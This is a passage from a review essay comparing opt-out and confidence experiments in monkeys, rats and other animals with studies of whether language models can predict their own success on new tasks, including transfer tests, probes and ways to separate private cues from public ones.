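This resembles the brightness task, where the monkeys had learned the discrimination but opted out far too often. But the strengths could have had other values, and the model would have fit an opt-out rate of 30% just as well. The model also has to allow for a change Brown made to stop monkeys from always opting out. For one monkey in the rotation task and two in the memory tasks, she doubled the number of touches required for the guaranteed pellet after any session in which the monkey had opted out of more than 70% of trials. In the model's terms, this weakened the opt-out until the answers could compete with it.

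The argument also applies to an animal that began with a habit tied to stimuli. Crystal and Foote accept that animals probably form such habits alongside the flat tendency. A transfer test removes only the habit, and the remaining tendency is enough to produce selective opting out. They conclude that transfer tests, though powerful in other areas of animal cognition, are "of limited utility here."

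The model could not explain an animal that opted out of harder tests more often than easier ones in a task it had never practiced, because a flat tendency to opt out would be competing with uniformly weak answers. None of the opt-out experiments above provides a clear example, and one would be hard to obtain. An animal that doesn't know what a task requires will find every test equally hard, so if it monitors itself, it should also decline them all. Some tests will be easy from the start only if the animal has already learned something relevant, such as a general rule for matching pictures. But that learning would also make some answers stronger than others, and the model could then predict more opting out on harder tests.

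Brown's monkeys could not answer until they had touched the check mark, so the answers didn't compete directly with opting out. As with Hampton's 2001 study, the model can therefore explain the results only with a further assumption, here that a strong pull toward one of the pictures also makes the check mark more attractive.

### Rats and capuchins

The argument affected research with rats. After their 2007 experiment with noises, Foote and Crystal planned to test whether rats would transfer the opt-out immediately to a new task, as monkeys had. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, recalls that models without metacognition then undermined the prospects for showing it in rats. Like Jozefowiez and colleagues, he now wants a working model of metacognition to compare with the associative ones.

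Yuki and Okanoya did report a successful transfer in rats in 2017, but the result came from two animals and a single test. Yuki and colleagues (2019) describe the results for rats, birds and capuchins as inconsistent, but they accept that some great apes and rhesus macaques have metacognition. Subias and colleagues consider the generalization tests in macaques to confirm the earlier evidence.

Most capuchins barely used the opt-out in the sparse-dense task, even when each mistake delayed them by 90 seconds, so they had little to transfer to a second task. Later work found that capuchins opt out appropriately when the experimenter sharply reduces their chance of guessing correctly. With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, which may be good enough for a capuchin that tolerates risk. Their earlier failure may therefore reflect risk tolerance rather than an inability to monitor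 themselves. Crystal similarly warns against using species differences to settle the matter, because a better procedure can overturn a long-standing negative result.

### Slow answers in every task

The betting by Kornell's monkeys is harder to explain with the flat tendency. The monkeys bet after answering, so their answers could no longer compete with the bets. If each bet had a constant strength, the monkeys would have favored the same bet whether they were right or wrong. The bets must therefore have depended on something that carried over from answering.

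Hampton proposes that the monkeys' cue was how long they took to answer. Kornell and colleagues found that their monkeys took longer to give wrong answers and answers on which they then bet low. A monkey could have learned in the perceptual tasks that slow answers tend to lose tokens, and then bet low after any slow answer. This habit would carry over to the memory task because hard tests slow a monkey down there too. Changing the task removes the particular stimuli a monkey could have learned to opt out of, but slow answers still tend to be wrong.

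Response latency is a public cue, since an observer could measure and use it. As with dithering, a monkey can be slow without knowing that it is unsure. Brown suggests that the monkeys transferred weakly at first because they relied on how each display looked, and that a cue shared by all the tasks gained influence as the monkeys met more tasks. She has a private feeling of uncertainty in mind, but hesitation also occurred across the tasks and could have gained influence in the same way.

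One way to test the latency account is to find trials on which a subject is slow but accurate. Hampton points to a 1998 experiment in which two monkeys, Abel and Baker, saw four shapes in a row and then either judged whether another shape had been among them or opted out. Both monkeys opted out most often when the shape was new. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but Baker was usually right. If Baker was also slow on those trials, his opt-outs tracked his hesitation even when it didn't mean he was likely to be wrong. If he was fast, latency would not explain his opt-outs. Hampton suggested this check but did not have the response times to do it.

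A more direct control is to make the animal choose before it sees the test, as Brown did in her last experiment. Opting out still varied with difficulty, so hesitation over the test pictures can't fully explain it. But the monkeys did somewhat worse than when the pictures were visible. Brown suggests that the new order may have confused them, or that seeing the pictures had helped them judge their memory. Another possible reason is that they could no longer use hesitation as a cue, and the results fit all three explanations.

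Brown also argues against explaining each experiment separately, because she thinks monkeys are unlikely to switch suddenly from one cue to another when they meet a new task. If they had relied on hesitation until the last experiment, they would have needed a replacement ready in its first session. This favors a cue that all the tasks share, although the fading memory in Crystal and Foote's model could have replaced hesitation without any new learning about memory tests.

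If monkeys use one general signal of uncertainty, one might expect those that monitor themselves well in perception to do so in memory too. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) measured metacognitive efficiency in four monkeys, over 20 days each of a perception task and a memory task. Metacognitive efficiency is how well a monkey's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, given how good it is at the task. Daily accuracy in the two tasks was weakly correlated (r = 0.27), but efficiency showed no reliable correlation (r = 0.11, p = .32). This is only mild evidence against the general uncertainty that Brown proposes, because a single signal could still serve both tasks if it were noisier in one than in the other.

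## What counts as a new task for a language model?

Brown taught her monkeys the opt-out herself, so she knew where they had used it before she added it to the memory test. Outsiders know far less about how most language models were trained. Pretraining text includes exams and their mark schemes, students' complaints about the hard questions, and forum posts in which people admit they don't know the answer. Post-training may add thousands of sample refusals on subjects the developer does not list.

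A newly written question can't have appeared in a model's training data, but the cues that make it look hard probably did. The model may decline questions that mention obscure people, ask for exact dates or need many steps of calculation. The same cues occur in questions about trivia, law and medicine, so changing the subject doesn't remove them.

Language models carry good estimates of what people find hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics contest, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, just before it began to answer. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the difficulty scores. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.83 to 0.87, while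 probes for the model's own success rate on the same problems reached only 0.40 to 0.64. A formula that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so much of that difficulty could be predicted from the wording alone.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with correlations of 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty scores derived from language models' attempts, although the two kinds of score came from different sets of problems. A probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it when opting out. Still, a model that had learned to decline whatever people find hard could use this information to do so in many subjects.

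Models are easier to test than monkeys in one respect. Brown's monkeys could learn from feedback during the first session of a new task, but a researcher can prevent this with a model by asking each question in a separate conversation and giving no feedback.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

The closest match to Brown's procedure is to train a model to opt out, or to report its confidence, in one domain and then test it in another with its weights fixed. The researchers control only the last part of the model's training history.

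In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of them would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know." They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated known from unknown questions. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

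Their largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. When the researchers trained P(IK) on trivia, arithmetic, Python and stories together, the score on word problems, which they still left out of the training, rose to 0.75.

P(IK) did better on arithmetic than on trivia itself, but this may not reflect self-knowledge, because anyone can see that a sum with large numbers is harder than one with small numbers. On stories, P(IK) was low for nearly every item, so a model that opted out whenever it fell below 50% would have declined almost all of them, as two of Brown's monkeys did when they were first given the brightness task.

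P(IK) also responded to a kind of help not included in its training. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The increase is sensible, but an onlooker who saw the article would also have raised their estimate, so a public cue was enough to produce it.

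Kadavath's team saw that the model might just be learning how hard questions are in general, so they trained P(IK) in two equally capable models with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. P(IK) therefore carried a little information specific to each model.

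Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models on graded answers to estimate whether an answer was right. The estimates still worked in subjects almost absent from the training data, and transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. But the trained models could also judge other models' answers. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at telling LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones. This suggests that the estimates relied on public cues. *Masked by Consensus* and *Generalized Correctness Models* later found little or no consistent advantage for self-prediction on ordinary test sets.

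Mistral may have done well because it could read each answer and check it against its own knowledge. One of Kapoor's control experiments is closer to an opt-out, which comes before there is an answer to check. The team kept the record of which questions the model had got right but replaced its answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the estimator could learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. This estimator did much worse than the full version but about as well as a probe on the model's activations. The content of the questions was therefore enough on its own for a moderately good estimate of success.

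### Newer evidence on untrained tasks

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested transfer between subject areas and between ways of expressing confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to state this figure as its confidence. In a second kind of training, they taught the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

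The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. Training on ratings raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence ratings by an average of 0.17 on new questions from those sources. The table gives the AUROC in three domains it had not trained on.

| Test domain | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
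| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings helped in all three unfamiliar domains, but by only about 0.05 on average, less than a third of the gain in familiar ones. Training on one task, ratings or comparisons, did not improve the other. If the model had learned to read a single signal of uncertainty, some of that skill should have carried over. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that it learned two separate routines. But one signal may serve both tasks, with each kind of training teaching the model only how to turn it into one kind of output. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings. In a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, training on both made comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone.

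Park, Meyerson and colleagues reported wider transfer in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (February 2026). They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether its answer was correct. To train it, they made 32 slightly altered copies, scored each one and moved the model's weights toward the best-scoring copies, repeating this 750 times.

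Their main measure, d', compares how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first, so a d' of zero means that a "yes" gives no information about whether the model gets the question right. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters output "yes" for about 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, for a d' of 0.20. After training, the rates were 58% and 23%, and d' was 0.93.

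All the training used TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. The table shows d' before and after training for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. FreebaseQA, NQ Open and WebQuestions also contain factual questions, while ARC-Challenge contains school science questions that require reasoning.

| Questions | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 to 0.93 | 0.29 to 1.02 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
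| FreebaseQA | 0.30 to 1.12 | 0.27 to 1.17 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 to 0.79 | 0.34 to 0.84 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 to 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.19 to 0.53 |

The gains on untrained tasks were large for the other factual questions and mostly smaller for science reasoning, where even the best model ended at about half its trivia score. The smallest model also improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, but it answered fewer than one question in ten correctly in those languages, so it had little knowledge to monitor. The fact-based sets are not very new tasks, because a rule such as "say no when the name is obscure" would work in all of them.

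Park's team answered this objection using invented facts. They taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which brought its accuracy to about 51%, and then trained it on TriviaQA as before. Its d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although nobody had asked it whether it knew those answers. The fame of the events can't explain this, because they were made up. Unless the two halves differ in some visible way, an observer who saw only the questions could not tell which ones the model had learned.

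This is the best evidence here that a private cue can guide opting out on new material. Park and colleagues go further, concluding that the model refers to its own internal states rather than to the familiarity of the question. But the model saw half of the questions when it was taught their answers, so those questions may seem familiar whether or not it can recall the answers. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the model the other half of the questions during training without their answers. If it then claimed to know those answers as well, it would be responding to familiarity.

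### How new is new enough?

A task can be more or less new to a language model. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained predictors of success on activations from before the answer. The predictors also worked on new datasets within the same domain, which is a smaller change than Brown's move from perception to memory. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), a probe trained in some languages also worked in others, but it worked less well the more distant a language was from the training languages.

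Transfer between two tasks can also depend on which one the model was trained on. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that confidence training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, improved confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on the medical cases did not help with HotpotQA. A failed transfer in one direction therefore doesn't show that transfer in the other direction would fail.

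A confidence estimate can also remain useful on new tasks when the cutoff for opting out does not. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested an estimate read from a model's activations on six unfamiliar datasets. The estimate still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than every rival method. But with a fixed cutoff, 12% of the answers it accepted were wrong, up from 5% on familiar datasets, partly because the model was less accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Such a model would opt out of roughly the right questions, but too few of them. Training can reduce the problem. The method in *CALIBER* (2026), trained on mathematics, brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on science and trivia questions than the strongest rival that gave a single confidence estimate.

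### An arbitrary way to decline

People often write "I don't know," so a model may have learned which questions tend to come before those words. An experimenter can break that link by giving the opt-out a meaningless label. The experimenter might tell the model to reply K to decline a question and M to attempt it, then swap the letters for half of the trials. Swapping them also cancels out any general preference for one letter.

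*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) used arbitrary, context-dependent actions for this reason, including a game in which a model passes questions to a teammate. But Ackerman concedes that "post-trained meta-knowledge" remains a possible explanation, and reports that post-training seems to have biased some models against delegating.

The relabeling breaks a habit tied to particular words, but it does not change what the choice depends on. A model that can tell which questions people find hard can follow the instructions and reply K to those. The control is still useful because models do seem to form such habits. Park's team tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to express doubt about questions outside its knowledge. On the method's own measure, the model improved from 15% to 93%. When the team asked it directly whether it knew each answer, its d'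 fell from 0.44 to -0.24, meaning it said yes more readily to questions it got wrong than to questions it got right.

Models given Park's training passed a test of this kind. The researchers let them reply "I don't know" instead of answering, an option the training had never included. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the decision to answer or decline matched whether the model could answer correctly on 78% of questions, up from 60%. But "I don't know" is one of the most familiar ways to decline a question, so a meaningless letter would have been a stricter test.

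### Questions that look hard only to people

A third adaptation tests whether a model declines questions based on how hard people find them or on its own chance of success. The researcher picks some questions that people find hard but the model usually gets right, and others that people find easy but the model usually gets wrong. A model that has only learned what people find hard will decline the questions it usually gets right instead of those it usually gets wrong.

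Suppose a test has 100 questions that look hard to people, of which the model gets 90% right, and 100 that look easy, of which it gets 30% right. The model scores 60% if it must answer everything. If it declines the questions that look hard, it scores 30% on the rest. If it declines based on its own chance of success, it skips the ones that look easy and scores 90%. The chosen-forced advantage is -30 points in the first case and +30 in the second, while declining at random would leave it at zero.

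Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest that such questions exist. They had the open model GPT-OSS-20B reason at low, medium and high effort. As the effort increased, the correlation between the questions' difficulty for students and the probe's estimate of their difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probe also predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did. The study did not run the reversed test, because it did not offer the model an opt-out, but its materials could be used for one.

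If the model fails a question five times out of five, that may be partly bad luck, in which case the question will look easier on the next attempt. The researcher should therefore use one batch of answers to choose the questions and a fresh batch to score them.

A harder problem is that people now write about what language models do badly. Many accounts describe models miscounting the letters in a word, a task that is easy for a person. A newer model could decline such questions because its training text describes them as a weakness of models, so it would again be relying on a public cue. Researchers could avoid this by teaching a model invented facts. They could include obscure-sounding details, such as the middle name of a minor botanist in a fictional country, and leave out obvious ones, such as the country's capital. Neither people's sense of difficulty nor published accounts of models'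 weaknesses would then indicate which questions the model should decline.

The model should also fail the easy-looking questions because it doesn't know the answers, not because the questions are tricks. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models tasks in six domains. In five of the domains, he asked the models after each answer whether they would keep or withdraw it and whether they would bet on it. Six of the questions were designed to mislead. Seventeen models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every answer. This need not mean that the models cannot monitor themselves, since people are also confident when a trick question fools them. Questions that a model answers differently from one attempt to the next make a fairer test, because the model then has some uncertainty to detect.

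### What success and failure would mean

If a model that has learned to opt out of trivia questions also declines the legal questions it would probably get wrong, it can't be relying only on a list of trivia topics. It may still be using general signs of difficulty, or opting out by response competition. If it also passes with reversed questions, it isn't relying on the human notion of difficulty. Response competition could still explain the result, because the answers' scores could be low on exactly the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

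Post-training might also have taught the model to opt out in every subject, in which case no subject would count as a transfer test. The crudest result of such training is a model that responds the same way to every question. Five of Cacioli's models kept at least 95% of their answers in nearly every domain. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. These policies carry over perfectly to new subjects but involve no monitoring, so a transfer test has to score which questions a model declines rather than how many.

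A more refined policy would be selective in every domain, and behavior alone could not easily distinguish it from monitoring. Uneven results across domains might help tell the two apart. In Cacioli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 8 percentage points in one domain and 93 in another. But it got only two of the 88 questions in the second domain wrong, so the larger gap is weak evidence of how uneven its monitoring is.

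Failed transfer is weak evidence that a model cannot monitor itself. The model may have the signal but fail to express it in the new format, or it may apply a cutoff for opting out that suits only the old task. On reasoning problems, as Park and colleagues point out, it may have little information about whether it will succeed until it starts working. Capuchins likewise seemed unable to use the opt-out until experimenters made guessing less rewarding. But a clear failure does count against the idea that post-training taught the model to opt out appropriately on all tasks, including the new one.

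*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) still lists two questions as open: whether these skills are general or specific to a task, and how post-training shapes them. Developers are best placed to answer them. They could test a model before post-training, or exclude one domain from all post-training examples of declining and expressing doubt, then check whether the finished model opts out selectively in that domain. Pretraining would still have included examples of people admitting ignorance in that domain, unless the developers also invented the domain's facts.

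## What does a judgment made before the test rule out, and can a language model make one?

Kornell's monkeys bet sensibly as soon as they switched to a new task, but they could have been basing their bets on how slowly they had just answered. A monkey that must choose before the test appears can't use this cue, because it hasn't answered anything yet. It also has no pictures to look back and forth between. Hampton argues that choosing first also removes response competition, since no answers are available.

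An animal that chooses before the test can still base its choice on cues it already has. It may have heard the sound it will have to classify, sat through a long delay or grown drowsy, and any of these could predict failure. The value of a prospective judgment therefore depends on what happens before it.

### How early is the choice?

In Foote and Crystal's 2007 experiment, three rats heard a noise and could then choose whether to take a test, before they got the levers for classifying the noise as short or long. The noises had eight durations, of which the four shortest counted as short and the four longest as long. On two thirds of trials, two holes lit up after the noise, and the rat poked its nose into one to take the test or into the other to opt out. On the remaining trials, only the hole for taking the test lit up.

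The rats could not hesitate over the levers before choosing whether to take the test. But the levers were the same on every trial, and the difficulty came from the noise, which the rats had already heard. A rat could have learned that noises of intermediate length tend to bring less reward. Hampton points out that Foote and Crystal did not test their rats with new stimuli, which might have shown whether they had learned this. He has a stronger objection to a 2008 study of orangutans by Suda-King. The orangutans chose before the final test, but they could see the test materials while choosing, so he doubts that they made a prospective judgment at all.

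Pigeons have done badly when they had to choose before seeing the test. In the first experiment of Inman and Shettleworth's 1999 study, the opt-out appeared together with the test, so response competition could have produced any selective opting out. When the choice came before the test, the pigeons showed no good evidence of metacognition. The pigeons that Sutton and Shettleworth tested in 2008 didn't either, in experiments that borrowed several features of Hampton's work with monkeys. Evidently an animal can learn a memory task, and learn what the opt-out does, but still not choose well before the test.

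Memory tests suit prospective judgments better than the rats' task does. A noise of intermediate length is hard for every rat, but an animal may remember a picture on one trial and forget the same picture after the same delay on the next.

### Two monkeys and a missing picture

Hampton's 2001 experiment used matching to sample, in which an animal sees a picture, waits, and then has to pick it out from several others. Two rhesus monkeys worked with a new set of four clip-art pictures every day. Hampton gradually lengthened the delay until they made many mistakes but still did better than chance, so that they would sometimes forget the picture and he could test whether they noticed.

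He then added a choice at the end of the delay, before the test pictures appeared. On two thirds of trials the monkeys could take the test or opt out, and on the rest they had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Opting out always earned a primate pellet, which the monkeys liked less than a peanut.

The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. The delay had been the same on every test so far, so someone with a list of the pictures and times could hardly have predicted which tests the monkeys would fail. The pictures also changed daily, which gave the monkeys little chance to learn that some were harder than others. The difference in accuracy is therefore the experiment's best evidence that they used a private cue.

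A noise in the corridor or a bout of scratching could make a monkey forget the picture, and the monkey could learn to opt out after such interruptions, which an observer in the room could also notice. To check this, Hampton included trials on which the screen never showed a picture to remember. After the usual delay, the monkey chose whether to take the test. The monkeys overwhelmingly opted out. If they had been relying on interruptions, they should have taken these tests about as often as any others, because nothing had interrupted them.

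However, anyone watching the screen could have seen that the picture was missing and known that the monkey could only guess. The monkeys had no earlier experience of such trials, so they couldn't have learned that they went badly, but they might have opted out because something odd had happened. The no-sample probe alone is therefore weak evidence of a private cue, but it adds to the accuracy comparison by making interruptions an unlikely explanation for the monkeys' choices.

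Hampton mentions one way the monkeys' own behavior could still have guided them. They might have been attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, recognized the difference from their posture or level of arousal, and opted out when inattentive. This would also explain the no-sample trials only if the appearance of a sample is what makes a monkey attentive.

This doesn't seem far-fetched for a monkey that has spent months waiting for pictures, though Hampton treats it as a narrow exception. Posture can carry information through a delay. In early memory experiments that Hampton describes, a light showed an animal which of several doors hid food, and some animals solved the problem by keeping their bodies pointed at the right door until they could go. A monkey that sits up when it sees a picture and slowly slumps during the delay would have a usable cue. Observers could look for this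 by rating the monkey's posture on video before each choice and checking whether the ratings predicted its opt-outs, much as observers rated Natua's hesitation.

Hampton also tested delays of 12.5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 seconds. Both monkeys opted out more often after longer delays. As the delays grew, one monkey also became more accurate on the tests it chose than on those it had to take, as Inman and Shettleworth's standard requires. The other was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, so it could have been responding to the delay, which an observer can measure.

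The full pattern therefore came from a single monkey. Later experiments make it less likely that its result was a fluke. Subias and colleagues cite four other studies in which rhesus monkeys tended to opt out after longer delays or when they had no sample to remember.

### What seeing the test adds

Choosing before the test appears may remove useful cues as well as misleading ones. In *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019) compared early and later choices in eight monkeys that had already learned to opt out of perceptual and memory tests. In half of the sessions, the monkeys chose whether to take the test before its four pictures appeared. In the other half, they could see the pictures while choosing but could not select one until they had chosen to take the test.

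The rewards were the same as in Brown's transfer experiments. After sessions in which a monkey opted out too often or too rarely, the researchers again changed the number of touches needed to collect the guaranteed pellet. This adjustment couldn't have taught the monkeys which trials to decline, because the number stayed the same within a session.

The monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, whether they chose early (p = .003) or with the pictures in view (p < .001). This advantage was larger with the pictures in view (p = .004). Accuracy on forced tests did not differ reliably between the two conditions, so the monkeys apparently remembered about as much in both. In a second experiment, where they could look at the sample again instead of opting out, they also gained more from choosing with the pictures in view.

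Brown and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of memory. Working memory keeps a picture in mind during the delay, so a monkey can consult it at any time. Familiarity is a passive sense of having seen something before, and it arises only when the picture reappears. A monkey that chooses before the test pictures appear can use only working memory, while one that chooses after seeing them can use both.

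But showing the pictures during the choice also brings back the cues that an early choice removes. The monkeys took longer to choose when they could see the pictures. Brown and colleagues think this is because two kinds of memory contributed, but hesitating over the pictures would also slow a monkey down. And although the pictures didn't respond to touch, a monkey strongly drawn to one of them might have been more willing to take the test.

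In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) help separate these explanations by varying how many pictures the monkeys worked with. If the same four pictures come up on every trial, they are all familiar, so familiarity is a poor guide to which one was the sample. If the pictures come from a set of 12,000, the sample is usually the only one the monkey has seen recently.

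Monkeys find a large set much easier, so the researchers blurred those pictures until accuracy on forced tests fell to between 45% and 70%. They also ran a set of four degraded pictures, in case the degrading itself made a difference. Six monkeys completed 30 sessions with each set, and every session mixed early choices with choices made while the pictures were visible. The researchers fitted a regression to the single trials, and its coefficients imply these accuracies for a typical monkey:

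| Pictures | Early choice: forced tests | Early choice: chosen tests | Pictures in view: forced tests | Pictures in view: chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, full color | 64% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 4, degraded | 64% | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| 12,000, degraded | 65% | 74% | 64% | 78% |

With four pictures, the advantage of chosen over forced tests was about six points for early choices and eight for choices made with the pictures in view. With 12,000 pictures, it was about eight points for early choices and 14 with the pictures in view. The tests with small sets were about equally hard, so hesitation or a pull toward one picture should have helped there too. The results therefore favor familiarity as the explanation.

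The statistical support for the extra benefit with the large set is modest. Its p-value was .031 in the regression, but a simpler analysis of each monkey's averages showed no reliable effect of timing (p = .173), and that effect did not differ reliably between the sets (p = .147). Nasrini and colleagues prefer the regression because it uses every trial and so has more statistical power. But it allows the monkeys to differ only in overall accuracy, not in how much they gain from choosing, which can make a result from six animals look more certain than it is.

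The table also shows that the monkeys' choices before the test reflected their memory, but far from perfectly. If each test offered four pictures and a monkey either remembered the sample or guessed, then 64% accuracy on forced tests means that it had forgotten about 48% of the samples. Its 70% accuracy on the tests it chose to take means that it had still forgotten about 40% of those samples. A monkey that opted out whenever it had forgotten would have got every chosen test right.

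### Does a weak memory count?

Crystal and Foote accept that a fading memory guides the monkeys' choices, but they argue that a faded trace is still a primary representation because it still represents the picture, only weakly. In their response-strength model, such a trace is enough to produce the opt-outs, including those on no-sample trials.

The fact that a memory trace is internal does not show that using it is metacognitive, since, as Crystal and Foote say, all representations are internal. A monkey doing ordinary matching to sample also uses an internal trace when it touches the picture it remembers. If using such a trace were enough for metacognition, every successful match would be metacognitive. Crystal and Foote add that having one response for opting out and another for matching does not show that the monkey has two kinds of representation, since one trace could drive both responses.

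Hampton cares more about who has access to the trace. An observer could know which picture the monkey saw and how long it waited, but not whether the memory had survived on that trial. The strength of the memory is therefore private, like the psychologist's attempt to recall the title of Skinner's first book. Hampton expects an animal to learn about a private signal by the same rules as it learns about a light or a tone. Ten years after his review, Hampton (2019) wrote that some metacognition in animals appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

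Much of this disagreement is about what counts as metacognition. Both sides can accept that something about the monkey's memory, hidden from observers, influenced its choice, and still disagree about what the monkey detected. Hampton sketches three possibilities. The monkey might detect only that a memory is present, without knowing what it is a memory of. It might call up an image of the picture and judge how vivid that image is. Or it might try to recall the episode of seeing the picture and opt out if it can't.

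A signal that a memory is present could be the overall strength of the trace, which would be hard to distinguish from Crystal and Foote's account. Judging the vividness of a remembered image sounds more like second-order monitoring, because the judgment is about the memory rather than the picture. All three possibilities predict that the monkeys will opt out after long delays and when no sample appears, so Hampton's results don't show which is correct.

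Brain recordings might show whether a judgment about a memory simply reflects the memory's strength or requires further computation, which *Multiple Routes to Metacognitive Judgments of Working Memory* treats as an open question. In the study, macaques memorized sequences of locations and could sometimes take a smaller reward instead of recalling them, while researchers imaged the activity of cells in the prefrontal cortex. If the activity of some cells predicted opting out even among memories of equal strength, memory strength alone would not explain the choice.

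### Before the answer or before the question?

For a language model, an early judgment can come before the answer or before the question. In nearly all the work on models, it comes after the question but before the answer. Kadavath's P(IK), Park's yes-or-no question and the probes that Lugoloobi and Kale trained all predict success from the question alone, with no written answer to check. Like Foote and Crystal's rats, these models already have the whole problem but have not yet answered.

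Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A long passage that keeps changing direction may signal a coming mistake, and any reader could notice it. A researcher can remove this sign of hesitation by asking the model to choose before it writes any reasoning. Without written reasoning, a typical model can't be slow on a hard question in the way a monkey can, because it runs the same number of layers for every token.

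A judgment made before the test does not rule out public cues in the question, such as its length, its topic and any obscure names. A model that predicts its own success may be relying on these cues, much as a formula could estimate the difficulty of Lugoloobi's mathematics problems from their words alone.

A model also doesn't necessarily compute things in the order it writes them. It processes the question through many layers before it produces the first token of its reply, and those layers may already favor an answer by the time it writes its choice. A game in Ackerman's study suggests that this can happen. A model first answered a set of questions. Later it saw one of them again without its answer, and was told that the answer had been wrong and that it should choose another. In other prompts, used for comparison, it was told that the answer had been lost in transmission.

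Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. To avoid an answer it can't see, a model needs some indication of what that answer would be. But a model could also succeed by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier, and Ackerman checked for each. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, succeeded on both sets of questions in ways none of these strategies could explain. So at least some models seem able to use a likely answer before they write one. When such a model opts out "before answering," it may be more like a monkey that can already see the test pictures.

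A researcher can keep the model from working out an answer in advance by withholding the question and announcing only its topic. Suppose a model gets 85% of geography questions right and 45% of questions about minor chemists, and the test has 100 of each. If it must answer everything, it scores 65%. If it declines every question about minor chemists, it scores 85% on the rest, a chosen-forced advantage of 20 points. But it cannot predict which geography questions it will miss. Within each topic, it does no better on chosen tests than on forced ones, and anyone who had seen its past scores could have made the same choices.

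A researcher could also reveal part of the question, such as the chemist's name but not what the question will ask. The model could then respond to how much it knows about the chemist before it can compute an answer. But questions about well-known people are easier to answer, and an outsider can judge fame too, so the researcher would have to compare chemists who are about equally obscure.

Hampton's monkeys did not face this trade-off because they had seen the sample they needed to remember but not the test. A question about a chemist's birthplace has no separate sample. The model has nothing specific to judge until it reads the question, and by then it has everything it needs to start answering.

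### A choice with no answer attached

A researcher who has to show the question can still keep the answers from competing with the opt-out. Ackerman did this with a variant of his Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. In the main version, many recent models delegated somewhat more often on questions they had been unsure about in an earlier test. On multiple-choice questions, the model replied with either the letter of an answer or a letter for delegating, so response competition between these tokens could have produced the result.

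In the variant, the model saw the question but could reply only with a token for "answer" or "delegate." If it chose to answer, it saw the question again and answered it. To measure how unsure a model had been in the earlier test, Ackerman calculated the entropy of its token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the options. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 1.85. The maximum is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely.

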